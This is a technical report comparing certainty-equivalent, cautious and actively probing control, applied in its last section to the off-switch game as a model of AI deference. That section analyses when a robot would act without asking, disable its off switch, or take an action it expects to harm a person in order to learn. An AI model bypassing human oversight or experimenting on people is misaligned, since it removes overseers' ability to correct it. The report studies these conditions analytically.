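# Certainty-equivalent, cautious and actively probing control as models of AI deference

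## Dual control and its three workable approximations

Dual control is the problem of steering a system while still learning how it responds. Each action moves the system and provides information that can improve later actions. Steering and learning conflict because small, safe actions reveal little, while informative ones tend to disturb the system. The problem comes from control engineering, but economists have worked on it since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers know it as Bayesian reinforcement learning or the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

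The dual control problem has an exact solution in principle, but almost nobody can compute it, so engineers use three kinds of approximation. A certainty-equivalent controller treats its best estimate as the truth and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. A cautious controller allows for its present uncertainty, usually by acting less strongly, but does not plan to learn. An actively probing controller counts future learning among the benefits of an action and may act partly to gain information. An AI agent unsure of what people want has roughly the same options. It can act on its best guess, hold back, or find out more, for instance by asking. The three controllers are therefore candidate models of AI deference, meaning an agent's readiness to let a human decide what happens. The comparison is an analogy, and no single published work seems to develop it fully.

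### One unknown gain

Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960) and posed the problem of designing a statistically optimal dual controller. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described dual control as a mixture of trial actions "of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the plant to the required state.

A system with one state, one action and one unknown is enough to show the difficulty:

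x' = x + bu + e

Here x is the current state, u the action, x' the next state and e random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The target is x = 0, and the cost is x² summed over time. For example, x could be the error in a tank's water level and u the turn of an unlabelled valve. The gain b is how far the level moves per turn, and it is negative if the valve is fitted backwards. If b were known, the controller would choose u = −x/b, which would cancel the error in one move and leave only the noise.

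This controller does not know b, but it has a belief about b, a normal distribution with mean m and variance p. The running example uses x = 1, m = 0.5 and p = 1. The best guess is then that b is positive, but there is about a 31% chance under this belief that b is negative, in which case a push meant to reduce the error will increase it. Åström (1987) uses the same system in *Adaptive Control* to show the limits of ordinary feedback. When the sign of b is unknown, the controller has to learn something about b, because no fixed proportional rule works for both signs. A rule that shrinks errors under one sign makes them grow under the other.

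### The belief as part of the state

After each move the controller sees x' and can work out x' − x, which equals bu + e. That is a noisy measurement of b, and its quality depends on u, because a larger action lifts the signal further above the noise. Bayes' rule turns the measurement into a new belief:

p' = σ²p / (σ² + pu²)

m' = m + [pu / (σ² + pu²)] × (x' − x − mu)

The first formula is easier to read in terms of the precision, 1/p, which rises by u²/σ². Doubling the action therefore quadruples the information gained, and u = 0 yields none. The new variance depends on the action but not on the outcome, so the controller knows before it acts exactly how much uncertainty a given action will remove. It cannot know the new estimate m' in advance. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) shows, for a model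 with the same learning equations, that m' varies around m with variance p − p'.

Everything relevant in the past now fits into three numbers, x, m and p. Control theorists call this triple the hyperstate, or fold m and p together under the name belief state. The move is more than bookkeeping. The original problem had an unknown system in it. The new one has a larger system whose state includes the controller's own belief and whose rules of motion the controller knows completely, so the standard method of dynamic programming applies. Write V_k(x, m, p) for the lowest expected cost with k moves left, and set V_0 = 0. Then the Bellman recursion is

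V_k(x, m, p) = min over u of E[ x'² + V_{k−1}(x', m', p') ]

The term x'² is the immediate cost. The second term accounts for the value of learning, because u affects m' and p', which affect every later decision.

With one move left, the minimum has the closed form V_1 = σ² + px²/(m² + p). With two moves left, the controller must average this expression over everything it might observe after the first move. This means averaging p'x'²/(m'² + p'), where x' and m' are both random and m' appears in the denominator. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through a nearly identical toy system and find that the expectation has no closed form. A third move would require minimising that expectation and then averaging the minimum, and each earlier move would repeat both steps. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations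 to Dual Control*, attribute the intractability of the general problem to this alternation of minimising and averaging.

Åström and Helmersson computed the optimal law for one unknown gain by brute force in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). Dividing x by σ and m by √p reduces the three numbers to two, and Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, describes storing the function on a grid of 128 by 128 points. But with ten unknown coefficients, the belief alone has 65 dimensions (ten means and 55 variances and covariances), so a grid with 128 points along each is infeasible.

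Recent progress has been more theoretical than computational. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove that an infinite-horizon, discounted version of the problem has a unique optimal cost within a suitable class of functions and that the usual iterative methods converge to it. Their proof replaces the Gaussian noise with discrete noise, and they leave open how close the two problems are. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, obtains an explicit solution by minimizing worst-case rather than average cost. Rantzer's controller adds a random term to its action to improve what it learns until it has enough data, then becomes a deterministic certainty-equivalent controller.

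### Acting on the estimate

The certainty-equivalent law takes the formula for a known gain and puts the estimate in its place:

u = −x/m

The variance p does not appear in it, so a controller with m = 0.5 and p = 1 acts exactly like one with m = 0.5 and p = 0.001.

To see what this costs, expand the expected squared error after one move. It is

E[x'²] = (x + mu)² + pu² + σ²

The first term is the squared predicted error, which the certainty-equivalent law makes zero. The second is the risk from not knowing the gain, and it grows with the square of the action. In the running example, the law gives u = −2. The predicted next state is then 0, but the risk term is 4. Leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount whatever the action, the expected squared error is therefore 4. Doing nothing would give 1, so acting on the best available guess makes this error four times as large.

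Certainty equivalence goes wrong in Feldbaum's problem because the unknown multiplies the action. It is exactly optimal if the gain is known to be 1 and the unknown is instead a constant offset d, so that x' = x + u + d + e. Uncertainty about d then adds the same amount to the expected error whatever u is, and the controller learns about d equally fast whatever it does. Certainty equivalence is also optimal for a large and widely used class of problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the controller knows the dynamics and is unsure only of the current state. Wang and colleagues show from the recursion that if the certainty-equivalent action minimises the immediate cost, and the expected future cost does not depend on the action, then it also minimises their sum.

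### Hedging, and the turn-off failure

A cautious controller minimises the whole expected squared error, risk term included. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2m(x + mu) + 2pu = 0, and so

u = −mx / (m² + p)

This is the certainty-equivalent action multiplied by m²/(m² + p), a fraction near 1 when the estimate is precise and near 0 when it is poor. In the running example the fraction is one fifth, so the action shrinks to −0.4, the predicted next state is 0.8, and the expected squared error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The cautious law's only defect is that it optimizes just one move ahead. No other action does better on a single move, so the law is also the correct last step of every optimal dual controller.

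The defect shows in how much the two controllers learn about b. With noise variance 1, the certainty-equivalent action of −2 reduces the variance of b from 1 to 0.20, while the cautious action of −0.4 reduces it only to 0.86. Neither controller chooses its action in order to learn, so it is an accident that the reckless certainty-equivalent controller learns much more.

Now let m = 0, so that the controller's estimate favours neither sign of b. The cautious law gives u = 0, which reveals nothing about b, so m stays at 0, p stays at 1, and the next move is also u = 0. This is called turn-off. Uncertainty makes a cautious controller act so little that it never learns enough to act. Meanwhile, noise accumulates in x. Starting from x = 1 with noise variance 1, the expected squared error reaches 101 after a hundred moves. The controller still does nothing, although one or two large inputs at the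 start would probably have revealed which way the valve turns.

An estimate near zero causes trouble too, not only an estimate of exactly zero. With m = 0.1 and p = 1, the cautious action is about −0.1 and the variance falls by about 1%. The certainty-equivalent controller would choose −10, with an expected squared error of 100. If the gain also drifts over time, its variance grows between measurements. The cautious controller then acts less, which lets the variance grow further. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and is in general unsuitable for time-varying ones.

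### Probing by approximating the recursion

Active probing can be implicit or explicit. In the implicit form, the controller uses an approximation to the Bellman recursion that accounts for how today's action changes tomorrow's belief. Any probing follows from that calculation, with no separate reward for information. In the explicit form, the designer adds such a reward to a simpler objective.

The running example is small enough to compare the implicit form with an exact answer. Suppose two moves remain and the noise variance is 1. Numerical integration of the two-move recursion, done for this example and not taken from a published result, gives a best first action of about −0.67. This is two thirds larger in magnitude than the cautious action. It raises the expected squared error on the first move from 0.80 to 0.89 but lowers the expected cost of the second by about 0.19, because the controller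 makes its second move with a better estimate. The net gain of 0.10 is small against a total expected cost of about 4.4, but only one later move benefits, and the same information would be worth more if more moves remained.

Klenske and Hennig plot the average two-move cost for a toy system, and its lowest points lie on either side of zero, so even a controller with little idea of the right direction does best to push one way or the other. For longer horizons, they revive an algorithm that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. It first plans a path as if the current estimates were true, then expands the cost around that path to second order to approximate how much the remaining uncertainty adds to the cost. It tries different first actions, since each would leave a different amount of uncertainty. The controller takes the action with the lowest total cost and repeats the procedure at every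 step.

Approximating the recursion can go wrong in two ways. The first is a poor guess at future cost. If the controller assumes that the future costs m² + λp for some constant λ, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson show that information lowers the expected future cost only when λ is above 1. Below 1 the controller will avoid informative actions, because learning makes m' scatter, which raises the average of m'² by more than λp falls. The second is fixing the plan in advance. Many practical controllers choose a whole sequence of future actions at once, carry out the first, and then replan. Within such a plan no later action can respond to what the controller learns, so information has no value and the probing disappears. *A unifying vision of Particle Filtering and Explicit dual Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives this as the main reason for adding an explicit information term, which preserves some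 of the probing.

### Probing for a bonus

Explicit methods need less computation than implicit ones, and *An explicit dual control approach for constrained reference tracking* (2022) describes them as by far the more established, with implicit methods so far confined to very low-order problems. But explicit methods require someone to decide how much value to place on information. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) prefers an implicit method for that reason, even though it needs more computation. According to Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, many of the approximations start from the cautious controller and add a term to the loss function that reflects the quality of the estimates. More crudely, a designer can set a minimum size for the action or add a test signal to it.

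One explicit formula takes in all three controllers. Choose u to minimise the squared predicted error minus a bonus proportional to pu², which measures how much the action will teach:

(x + mu)² − rpu²

The solution is

u = −mx / (m² − rp)

With r = −1, the bonus becomes a penalty equal to the risk term, and the law is the cautious one. The controller is certainty-equivalent at r = 0 and probes when r is above 0. Ritschel presents this family but writes the objective with an expectation around the squared error. That expectation would add the risk term pu² and shift the scale by one, making r = 0 cautious and r = 1 certainty-equivalent, but the law on the slide matches the objective without it. On the shifted scale, certainty equivalence is, oddly, cautious control plus a bonus for information that exactly cancels the risk.

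In this family the prober acts more strongly than both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controllers. At r = 0.1 the running example gives u = −3.33, which the table lists with the other first actions. The last column gives the total expected squared error over two moves, including noise, when the second move follows the cautious law. Those totals, like the −0.67, come from numerical integration of the example.

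| First action | u | Expected squared error after one move, noise left out | Variance of b afterwards | Total over two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| Cautious (r = −1) | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 4.4 |
| Best for two moves | −0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| Certainty-equivalent (r = 0) | −2 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Probing (r = 0.1) | −3.33 | 11.6 | 0.08 | 14.5 |

The explicit prober learns the most but incurs far too much error doing so, at least with so little time left to use the knowledge. Its bonus also grows without limit as u grows, so once rp exceeds m² (in the example, once r passes 0.25) the objective has no minimum, and the formula returns the worst action instead of the best. At m = 0 it returns u = 0 for any positive r, which is turn-off again. A bonus that levels off avoids this. Ritschel also lists a version that adds a penalty on the remaining variance,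 p', to the full expected squared error. For m = 0, x = 1, p = 1 and a penalty of 4 per unit of variance, the best actions are u = 1 and u = −1, equally good, so the controller picks either one and learns from the result.

The strength of a controller's action is therefore a poor guide to its type. In the two-move example, the optimal action lies between the cautious and the certainty-equivalent ones. For longer horizons, Åström reports that the optimal law acts more strongly than either when the estimate is poor and the error is moderate, but stays close to the cautious law when the error is large. A large action may come from a controller that is probing to learn the gain or from one that ignores the uncertainty in its estimate. To tell them apart, one has to vary what there is to learn, or how much time remains to use it, and see whether the action changes.

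## Tests of the three controllers on simple systems

Simulations and theorems appear to give conflicting evidence about which controller does best. Certainty equivalence usually does worst in short simulations where the gain is poorly known, but theorems show that over long runs of linear systems it does about as well as any method can if some random noise is added to its actions. Much of the difference comes from how accurate the initial estimate is and how much a controller learns from actions that aren't chosen to gather information.

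### A two-step experiment

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, compared the controllers on a system much like the unlabelled valve:

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) + c + noise

The state starts at 0 and should stay there, but the constant c pushes it away at every step. The controller knows a and c. Its belief about the gain b is normal with variance 0.5, and it has two moves. The cost is

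½[q·x(1)² + x(2)²] + ½r[u(0)² + u(1)²]

where q is the weight on the intermediate state and r is the charge for acting.

Each first action was simulated 10,000 times. Each run drew a true value of b from the belief, applied the action, updated the belief and made a second move. The second move always followed the cautious law, which is optimal for the last step, so the controllers differ only in their first move. This favors certainty equivalence, because its own second move would have performed worse on average.

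The cautious controller in this study is "open-loop optimal feedback" (OLOF), which plans slightly further ahead than the one-step law. A recalculation from the published settings, which is not in the paper, reproduces OLOF's first actions if OLOF plans both moves as if its belief will never change. The probing controller, CL (for "closed-loop"), is the 1973 algorithm that Klenske and Hennig later revived. Bar-Shalom and Tse found the optimum by searching over first actions.

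In case II, a = 0.7, the prior mean of b is −0.5, c = 3.5, the noise variance is 0.2, q = 1 and r = 0.2. The table describes the other cases by how they differ from case II. Each cell gives the first action, then the average cost.

| Case | Setting | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious (OLOF) | Probing (CL) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | r = 1 | 2.53; 18.16 | 1.71; 17.24 | 1.33; 17.35 | 1.63; 17.23 |
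| II | as above | 5.30; 17.18 | 2.69; 12.53 | 2.00; 12.65 | 2.46; 12.50 |
| III | noise variance 1 | 5.30; 18.47 | 2.69; 14.55 | 2.04; 15.07 | 2.85; 14.54 |
| IV | prior mean of b is 0 | 0; 24.10 | 0; 24.10 | 2.40; 18.70 | 1.67; 17.60 |
| V | c = 1, noise variance 0.5 | 1.51; 2.114 | 0.77; 1.889 | 0.58; 1.933 | 0.89; 1.881 |
| VI | as V, but a = 0.25 | 1.25; 1.563 | 0.62; 1.414 | 0.55; 1.422 | 0.70; 1.411 |
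| VII | a = 0.25, c = 1, q = 0 | 0.34; 0.656 | 0.49; 0.633 | 0.08; 0.681 | 0.85; 0.605 |

The prober chooses its first action to minimize the sum of three terms. The deterministic term is what the plan would cost if every estimate were exact. The caution term is the cost of uncertainty that the action cannot reduce but can make more or less harmful. Like the risk term of the previous section, it grows with the action. The probing term is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain after the next observation, and it shrinks as the action grows. In case I, the deterministic term alone is lowest at the certainty-equivalent action of 2.53, but the caution term rises so steeply that the sum is lowest at 1.33. In six of the seven cases, the prober acts less strongly than the cautious controller.

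### Learning by accident

Certainty equivalence is worst, or joint worst, in the first six cases and beats the probing controller only in case VII. Bar-Shalom and Tse rank it the same way, but they also describe the differences between the algorithms as small, which the table only partly supports. The cautious controller comes within half a percent of the optimum in five cases, but certainty equivalence is 37% worse than the optimum in cases II and IV.

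They give two reasons why caution succeeds. First, the horizon is short, so only one later move can use what is learned from the first. Second, the cautious controller learns by accident. In case II it has to push against the constant c, and by the updating formula of the previous section, its push of 2.69 reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.03. Certainty equivalence pushes twice as hard and gets the variance below 0.01, but there is little left to learn once the variance is down to 0.03.

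In case IV the best estimate is that the action has no effect. The cautious controller does nothing. The certainty-equivalent controller also does nothing, because it treats the gain as exactly zero and acting is penalized. This inaction, called turn-off, gives a loss of 24.10 over the two moves. MacRae's and Chow's algorithms, which were designed to allow for learning, also set the action to zero. The probing controller's action is too large, at 2.40 against an optimum of 1.67, but it still removes about five sixths of the avoidable loss.

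Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution dominates probing in every case but IV. In case VII, this is true of their prober, whose action of 0.08 is well below the certainty-equivalent 0.34, but not of the optimal action, which is 0.85. Case VII does not penalize the intermediate state, so the prober could experiment at this step with little penalty, yet it learns almost nothing and finishes last. Although the prober is designed to account for future learning, its approximation evidently misjudged what the information was worth.

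### Longer runs

*First Order Dual Control* (Norman, 1976) tests the three controllers on a ten-period problem with three unknown coefficients. The task was to hold the state at zero for nine periods and hit a target in the tenth, and each result is an average over 100 runs. With a final target of 0, the average cost was 9.7 for the cautious controller, 10.5 for the probing controller and 17.4 for the certainty-equivalent controller. With a final target of 100, the costs were 163 for probing, 1,726 for certainty equivalence and 3,512 for caution. A controller that knew the coefficients would have had a cost of 54. The distant target makes early knowledge of the coefficients valuable. The certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers both ignore future learning, and neither was consistently better than the other.

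Norman also found a setting where caution beat probing repeatedly, by 15.9 to 20.5 over three sets of runs. In one run, the true gain was 1, but the prober estimated it at 0.157. It made a first push of −8.1, expecting to move the state by about 1.3, and the state went to −8.4. The prober's loss was 47.7, against 12.4 for the cautious controller. A prober has to use the same poor model that an experiment is meant to improve to estimate how much loss the experiment will cause. When Norman raised the final target to 1,000 in this setting, the prober won again by a wide margin.

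Klenske and Hennig compared three learning controllers over 50 random seeds: their approximate dual controller, a certainty-equivalent one, and a certainty-equivalent one with a bonus for reducing uncertainty. They did not test a cautious controller. An oracle that knew the true parameters provided a lower bound.

| Task | Oracle | Certainty-equivalent | With exploration bonus | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
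| One unknown gain, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Cart with a cost-free period | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| Cart with one irrelevant unknown | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Cart with drifting parameters | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The dual controller has the lowest average cost of the three in every task, but given the spread between runs, its lead over certainty equivalence is clear only in the second task. In that task, a cart on an uneven slope must hold still, then has a few steps in which errors are not penalized, and then must move precisely. The dual controller waits until the unpenalized steps to experiment, while the bonus controller experiments from the start because its objective does not account for those steps.

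The bonus controller does worse than no probing in all four tasks. In the third, the cart will cross only one of two unknown stretches of slope, and the controller sometimes probes to learn about the other. In the fourth, the model lets the parameters drift, so uncertainty about a stretch keeps growing after the cart has left it, and the controller keeps disturbing the cart to reduce that uncertainty. The bonus rewards information whether or not any later decision depends on it. By analogy, an AI agent rewarded only for becoming less uncertain about its user would have reason to ask questions whose answers wouldn't affect its decisions.

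Åström tested a dual controller on the one-gain system of the previous section, over a much longer run of 4,000 steps. The gain varied tenfold in size and changed sign at step 2,000. The controller handled this with little difficulty. It began probing well before the sign change and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. A cautious controller would risk turn-off at that point, but Åström ran no other controller on the same problem. The simulation therefore shows that dual control can handle such a system, but doesn't measure its advantage over other methods.

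### The case for certainty equivalence

The best defence of certainty equivalence comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem with dynamics x' = Ax + Bu + noise, where A and B are matrices, and a quadratic cost on the state x and action u. The controller is given the cost but not the matrices. Suppose its estimates of A and B are each within ε of the true values. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that if ε is small enough, acting on the estimates gives a cost that exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². An error in the model produces a proportional error in the control law, and because the cost is flat around the best law, the excess cost grows only with the square of that error. For an earlier robust controller, which explicitly allowed for model error, the guaranteed bound was proportional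 to ε.

Mania and colleagues note that theory guarantees stability only for a much smaller ε under certainty equivalence than under the robust controller, and they conclude that robustness is important at moderate uncertainty. A later version of the result, in Simchowitz and Foster's *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), requires the error in each matrix to be below 1/(54‖P‖⁵), where ‖P‖ measures how costly the system is to control. Since ‖P‖ is at least 1 in their units, the threshold is below 0.02. Proven thresholds tend to be conservative, but Bar-Shalom and Tse's controllers began with far more uncertainty, a standard deviation of 0.71 around a mean of −0.5 or 0, so the theorems and the simulations cover different situations.

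Theorists judge a controller that learns as it goes by its regret, which is its total loss over T steps minus the loss of the best controller with full knowledge of the system. Pure certainty equivalence can do poorly on this measure because the controller can settle on a wrong model that its own data never contradict. In the scalar case, if the controller always plays u = Kx, then x' = (a + bK)x + noise, and the data give information only about the sum a + bK. Raising b by δ and lowering a by Kδ would produce the same data, but the best K would generally be different.

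Random noise in the actions breaks the tie. Over T steps, noise of variance s² adds about Ts² to the regret. The model error shrinks like 1/(s√T), and each step's regret from it is proportional to its square, which adds about 1/s² over T steps. The sum Ts² + 1/s² is smallest at s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this is how Mania and colleagues obtain regret of order √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

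Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm improves on this rate in general. For any sufficiently non-degenerate system and any algorithm, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order √T. Certainty equivalence with added noise matches this bound, including its dependence on the number of states and inputs. More sophisticated probing may reduce regret by a constant factor, which could matter over a short run, but cannot improve the rate.

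In the previous section's terms, however, certainty equivalence with added noise is already a crude form of probing, because the noise is a test signal. Simchowitz and Foster also point out that in general reinforcement learning with discrete states, the same naive strategy can take time exponential in the horizon. These theorems also assume that the cost function is known, whereas an agent unsure of what people want is unsure of the cost function, so they support certainty equivalence for such an agent only by analogy.

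Their algorithm also needs a starting controller that already keeps the system stable. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) says that existing methods that fit a model first need either such a controller or a very small initial error. It avoids this requirement by adjusting the control law directly. For the unlabelled valve, anyone who has a stabilising controller already knows the sign of b, because the rule u = Kx stabilises x' = x + bu only if bK lies between −2 and 0.

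### When certainty equivalence needs no lasting noise

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) relates the growth of regret to whether the controller is identifiable, for systems close to a known model. Some errors in the model can't be detected while the controller behaves optimally. The controller is identifiable if none of those errors would change the optimal behaviour. Regret can then grow as slowly as log T, and otherwise it grows like √T. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, these rates give about 9 and 100.

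*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) drops the need for a known nearby model and extends the condition to problems in which some actions carry no penalty. Its controller adds noise for a warm-up period of order log T, then follows certainty equivalence without added noise, and its regret is at most of order log² T. This method too needs an initial stabilising controller. The scalar system shows why having no penalty on actions helps. The best law is then K = −a/b, and the invisible errors scale a and b by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged, so the controller can find the best law without learning a or b. If actions are penalised, the same errors do change the best law, and the condition fails.

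They also prove that regret of order √T remains unavoidable in a family of systems where the best action is close to zero and the sign of the unknown parameter determines which way to push. This resembles Bar-Shalom and Tse's case IV, except that here even the correct action provides almost no information.

*Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (Liu, 2026) covers systems that the controller observes only partly and through noise. For a known, bounded family of candidate systems, the best achievable regret is bounded, logarithmic in T, a power of T with exponent below 1, or linear in T. A policy that uses limited probes attains these rates without being given a stabilising controller. Linear regret means that the controller never learns to do better. In Liu's example, an unknown parameter affects a hidden quantity that enters the cost but never influences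 any measurement, so no probe can reveal how to act. An AI agent would be in a similar position if nothing it observed depended on whether people were satisfied with the result. Liu shows that when the cost depends only on the controller's measurements and actions, the best achievable regret grows no faster than √T.

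## The three controllers in the off-switch game

In the unlabelled valve example, the goal was known but the response was not. An AI agent working for a person often faces the reverse problem, in which it can predict what an action will do but is unsure whether the person wants it done. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced this problem to a single decision, which is simple enough to show what each of the three controllers would do. They do not discuss dual control. This report extends their model by matching the controllers to robots in the game, and the worked numbers below are part of that extension unless a source is named.

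### What an answer is worth

A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act, for a payoff of U, switch itself off, for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot aims only to get the human the best payoff. Disabling the off switch counts as acting, because the human has no say in either case. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress that the model fits any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a person, which makes proposing and waiting a form of asking.

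A rational human approves the action if U is positive and refuses if U is negative, so asking always yields the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't ask has to go by its average expectation, and the best it can get is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from asking is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is the value of information about the sign of U, which is how much better the robot expects to do by deciding after it learns the sign than before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same parallel with the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. If E[U] is positive, the gain is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is.

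For a normal belief with a positive mean m and standard deviation s, the gain is

sφ(m/s) − mΦ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Take two robots that both expect the action to be worth 1. The unsure robot has a standard deviation of 2. It sees a 31% chance of harm, averaging 1.28 when it happens, so asking gains it 0.396. The confident robot has a standard deviation of 0.5. It sees a 2.3% chance of harm, averaging 0.19, and asking gains it only 0.004.

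### Acting on the mean

A certainty-equivalent robot replaces either belief with its mean and treats U as exactly 1. A rational human would then be sure to approve, so asking and acting both yield 1, and the robot is indifferent between them at both levels of uncertainty. Yet under its full belief, asking would raise the expected payoff by 0.396 at one of those levels.

Even a slight disadvantage to asking breaks this indifference and makes the robot act. For example, asking might reduce the payoff by 0.001, or the human might refuse a good action one time in a hundred, which lowers the expected payoff of asking to 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that for a robot certain of U, asking is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. The certainty-equivalent robot behaves as if it were certain of U, whether or not the evidence supports that certainty.

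### Weighing the uncertainty

Suppose the robot keeps its whole belief about U but, like the cautious controller, does not plan to learn, so it treats the human's answer as unrelated to U. If the human approves with probability q, asking is worth q times E[U], which is less than the value of acting unless q is 1. The robot therefore never has a reason to ask, and it compares acting, worth E[U] = 1, with switching off, worth 0. It acts at both levels of uncertainty, like the certainty-equivalent robot.

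The two robots behave alike because expected utility is linear in the unknown reward. The valve's risk term came from squaring the error, but here the payoff is U itself, so spreading the belief more widely around the same mean does not change E[U]. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the general result that, in standard decision problems, an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with the average reward function without changing its behavior.

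Caution returns if the loss is curved or the robot is risk-averse. If the human's loss were the squared distance from some desired result, and the unknown multiplied the size of the robot's action, the valve's risk term would reappear and the robot would do less. A risk-averse robot might score each option by its mean minus one standard deviation. Acting would then score 1 − 2 = −1 for the unsure robot, which would switch itself off without consulting anyone, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the confident one, which would act. If the same decision came up the next day, the unsure robot's belief would be unchanged and it would switch itself off again, which is the turn-off failure.

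In this game, a cautious AI may well abstain too much, but caution alone gives it no reason to defer by asking.

### Anticipating the answer

The robot that corresponds to the actively probing controller works out beforehand how an answer would change what happens. Only this kind of robot asks. It does so whenever the gain exceeds the penalty for asking, so with a penalty of 0.1, the unsure robot asks and the confident one acts without asking.

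Caution can strengthen this motive. Suppose the robot is risk-averse, with an exponential utility function that values a normally distributed gamble at its mean minus half its variance. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (2008) derives a closed-form value of information for this kind of decision. For the unsure robot, acting is now worth −1, switching off 0, and asking 0.71. An answer is therefore worth 0.71 to the unsure robot, nearly twice as much as before, and 0.012 to the confident robot, about three times as much as before.

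The value of an answer also depends on how many decisions it settles. If one answer settles ten identical decisions, the unsure robot (without risk aversion) will give up as much as 3.96 to get it, ten times the one-decision gain. It then stops asking, because it has nothing left to learn about whether to act. If the ten decisions were unrelated, it would give up at most 0.396 for each answer and would keep asking.

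This assumes that the robot can learn about U only by asking. Suppose it can also see how the first action affects the human. It can then act once, for an expected payoff of 1, and repeat the action only if the result was good, for an expected total of 1 + 9 × 1.396 = 13.56. Asking first yields 13.96 minus any payoff lost by asking. The largest loss the robot will accept to get an answer therefore falls from 3.96 back to 0.396.

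A probing robot defers only when asking is the better way to learn. Otherwise, it may take an action that it expects to be harmful. Let the mean be −1 and the standard deviation 2. Trying the action once loses 1 on average, but the knowledge is worth 0.396 in each of the nine later decisions, for a net gain of 2.56. Asking first would yield 3.96 minus the utility lost by asking. If that loss exceeds 1.40, the robot prefers to experiment on the human.

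### Telling the robots apart

These differences give each robot a recognisable pattern of behaviour. The table applies when the mean is positive, the human is rational, asking carries a small penalty and the robot can learn only by asking.

| Robot | Uncertainty rises, mean unchanged | Asking becomes more expensive | More identical decisions remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | Keeps acting | No change | No change |
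| Cautious, scoring by the mean | Keeps acting | No change | No change |
| Cautious, mean minus one standard deviation | Acts, then abstains | No change | No change |
| Probing | Acts, then asks | Asks less, acts more | Asks at lower uncertainty, then stops once answered |

With a mean of 1, the risk-averse cautious robot begins to abstain when the standard deviation exceeds 1. If asking reduces utility by 0.1, the probing robot begins to ask when the standard deviation exceeds about 1.07, or about 0.58 if the answer would settle ten decisions.

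No test in this game can distinguish the controllers in the first two rows, although they behaved very differently with the valve. A single question doesn't identify a prober either, since a robot with a fixed rule to ask before every action would also ask. Unlike a prober, that robot would keep asking when the penalty for asking rose, and would ask again after an answer that had already settled the matter.

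### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes approve bad actions and refuse good ones. For a robot inclined to act, asking changes the outcome only when the human refuses, because after an approval it acts as it would have anyway. The gain from asking is the harm that refusals prevent minus the benefit they block. It is positive exactly when the refused actions are bad on average, which means that a refusal would persuade the robot not to act.

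Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever is at stake. The unsure robot gains from asking if that probability is below 22%, and the confident robot gains if it is below 0.4%. Wängberg and colleagues extend the calculation to any belief and to humans who err at different rates on good and bad actions. The robot then needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the action's average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case.

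Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when much is. The human approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time. By numerical integration, asking still gains the unsure robot 0.21, but it would lose the confident one 0.23. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain has the form

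σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the off switch were pressed at random. The first term offsets this loss, and is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers track U closely. The paper's example of a robot that should not ask is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler pressing the off switch would be little evidence of whether the car was doing it.

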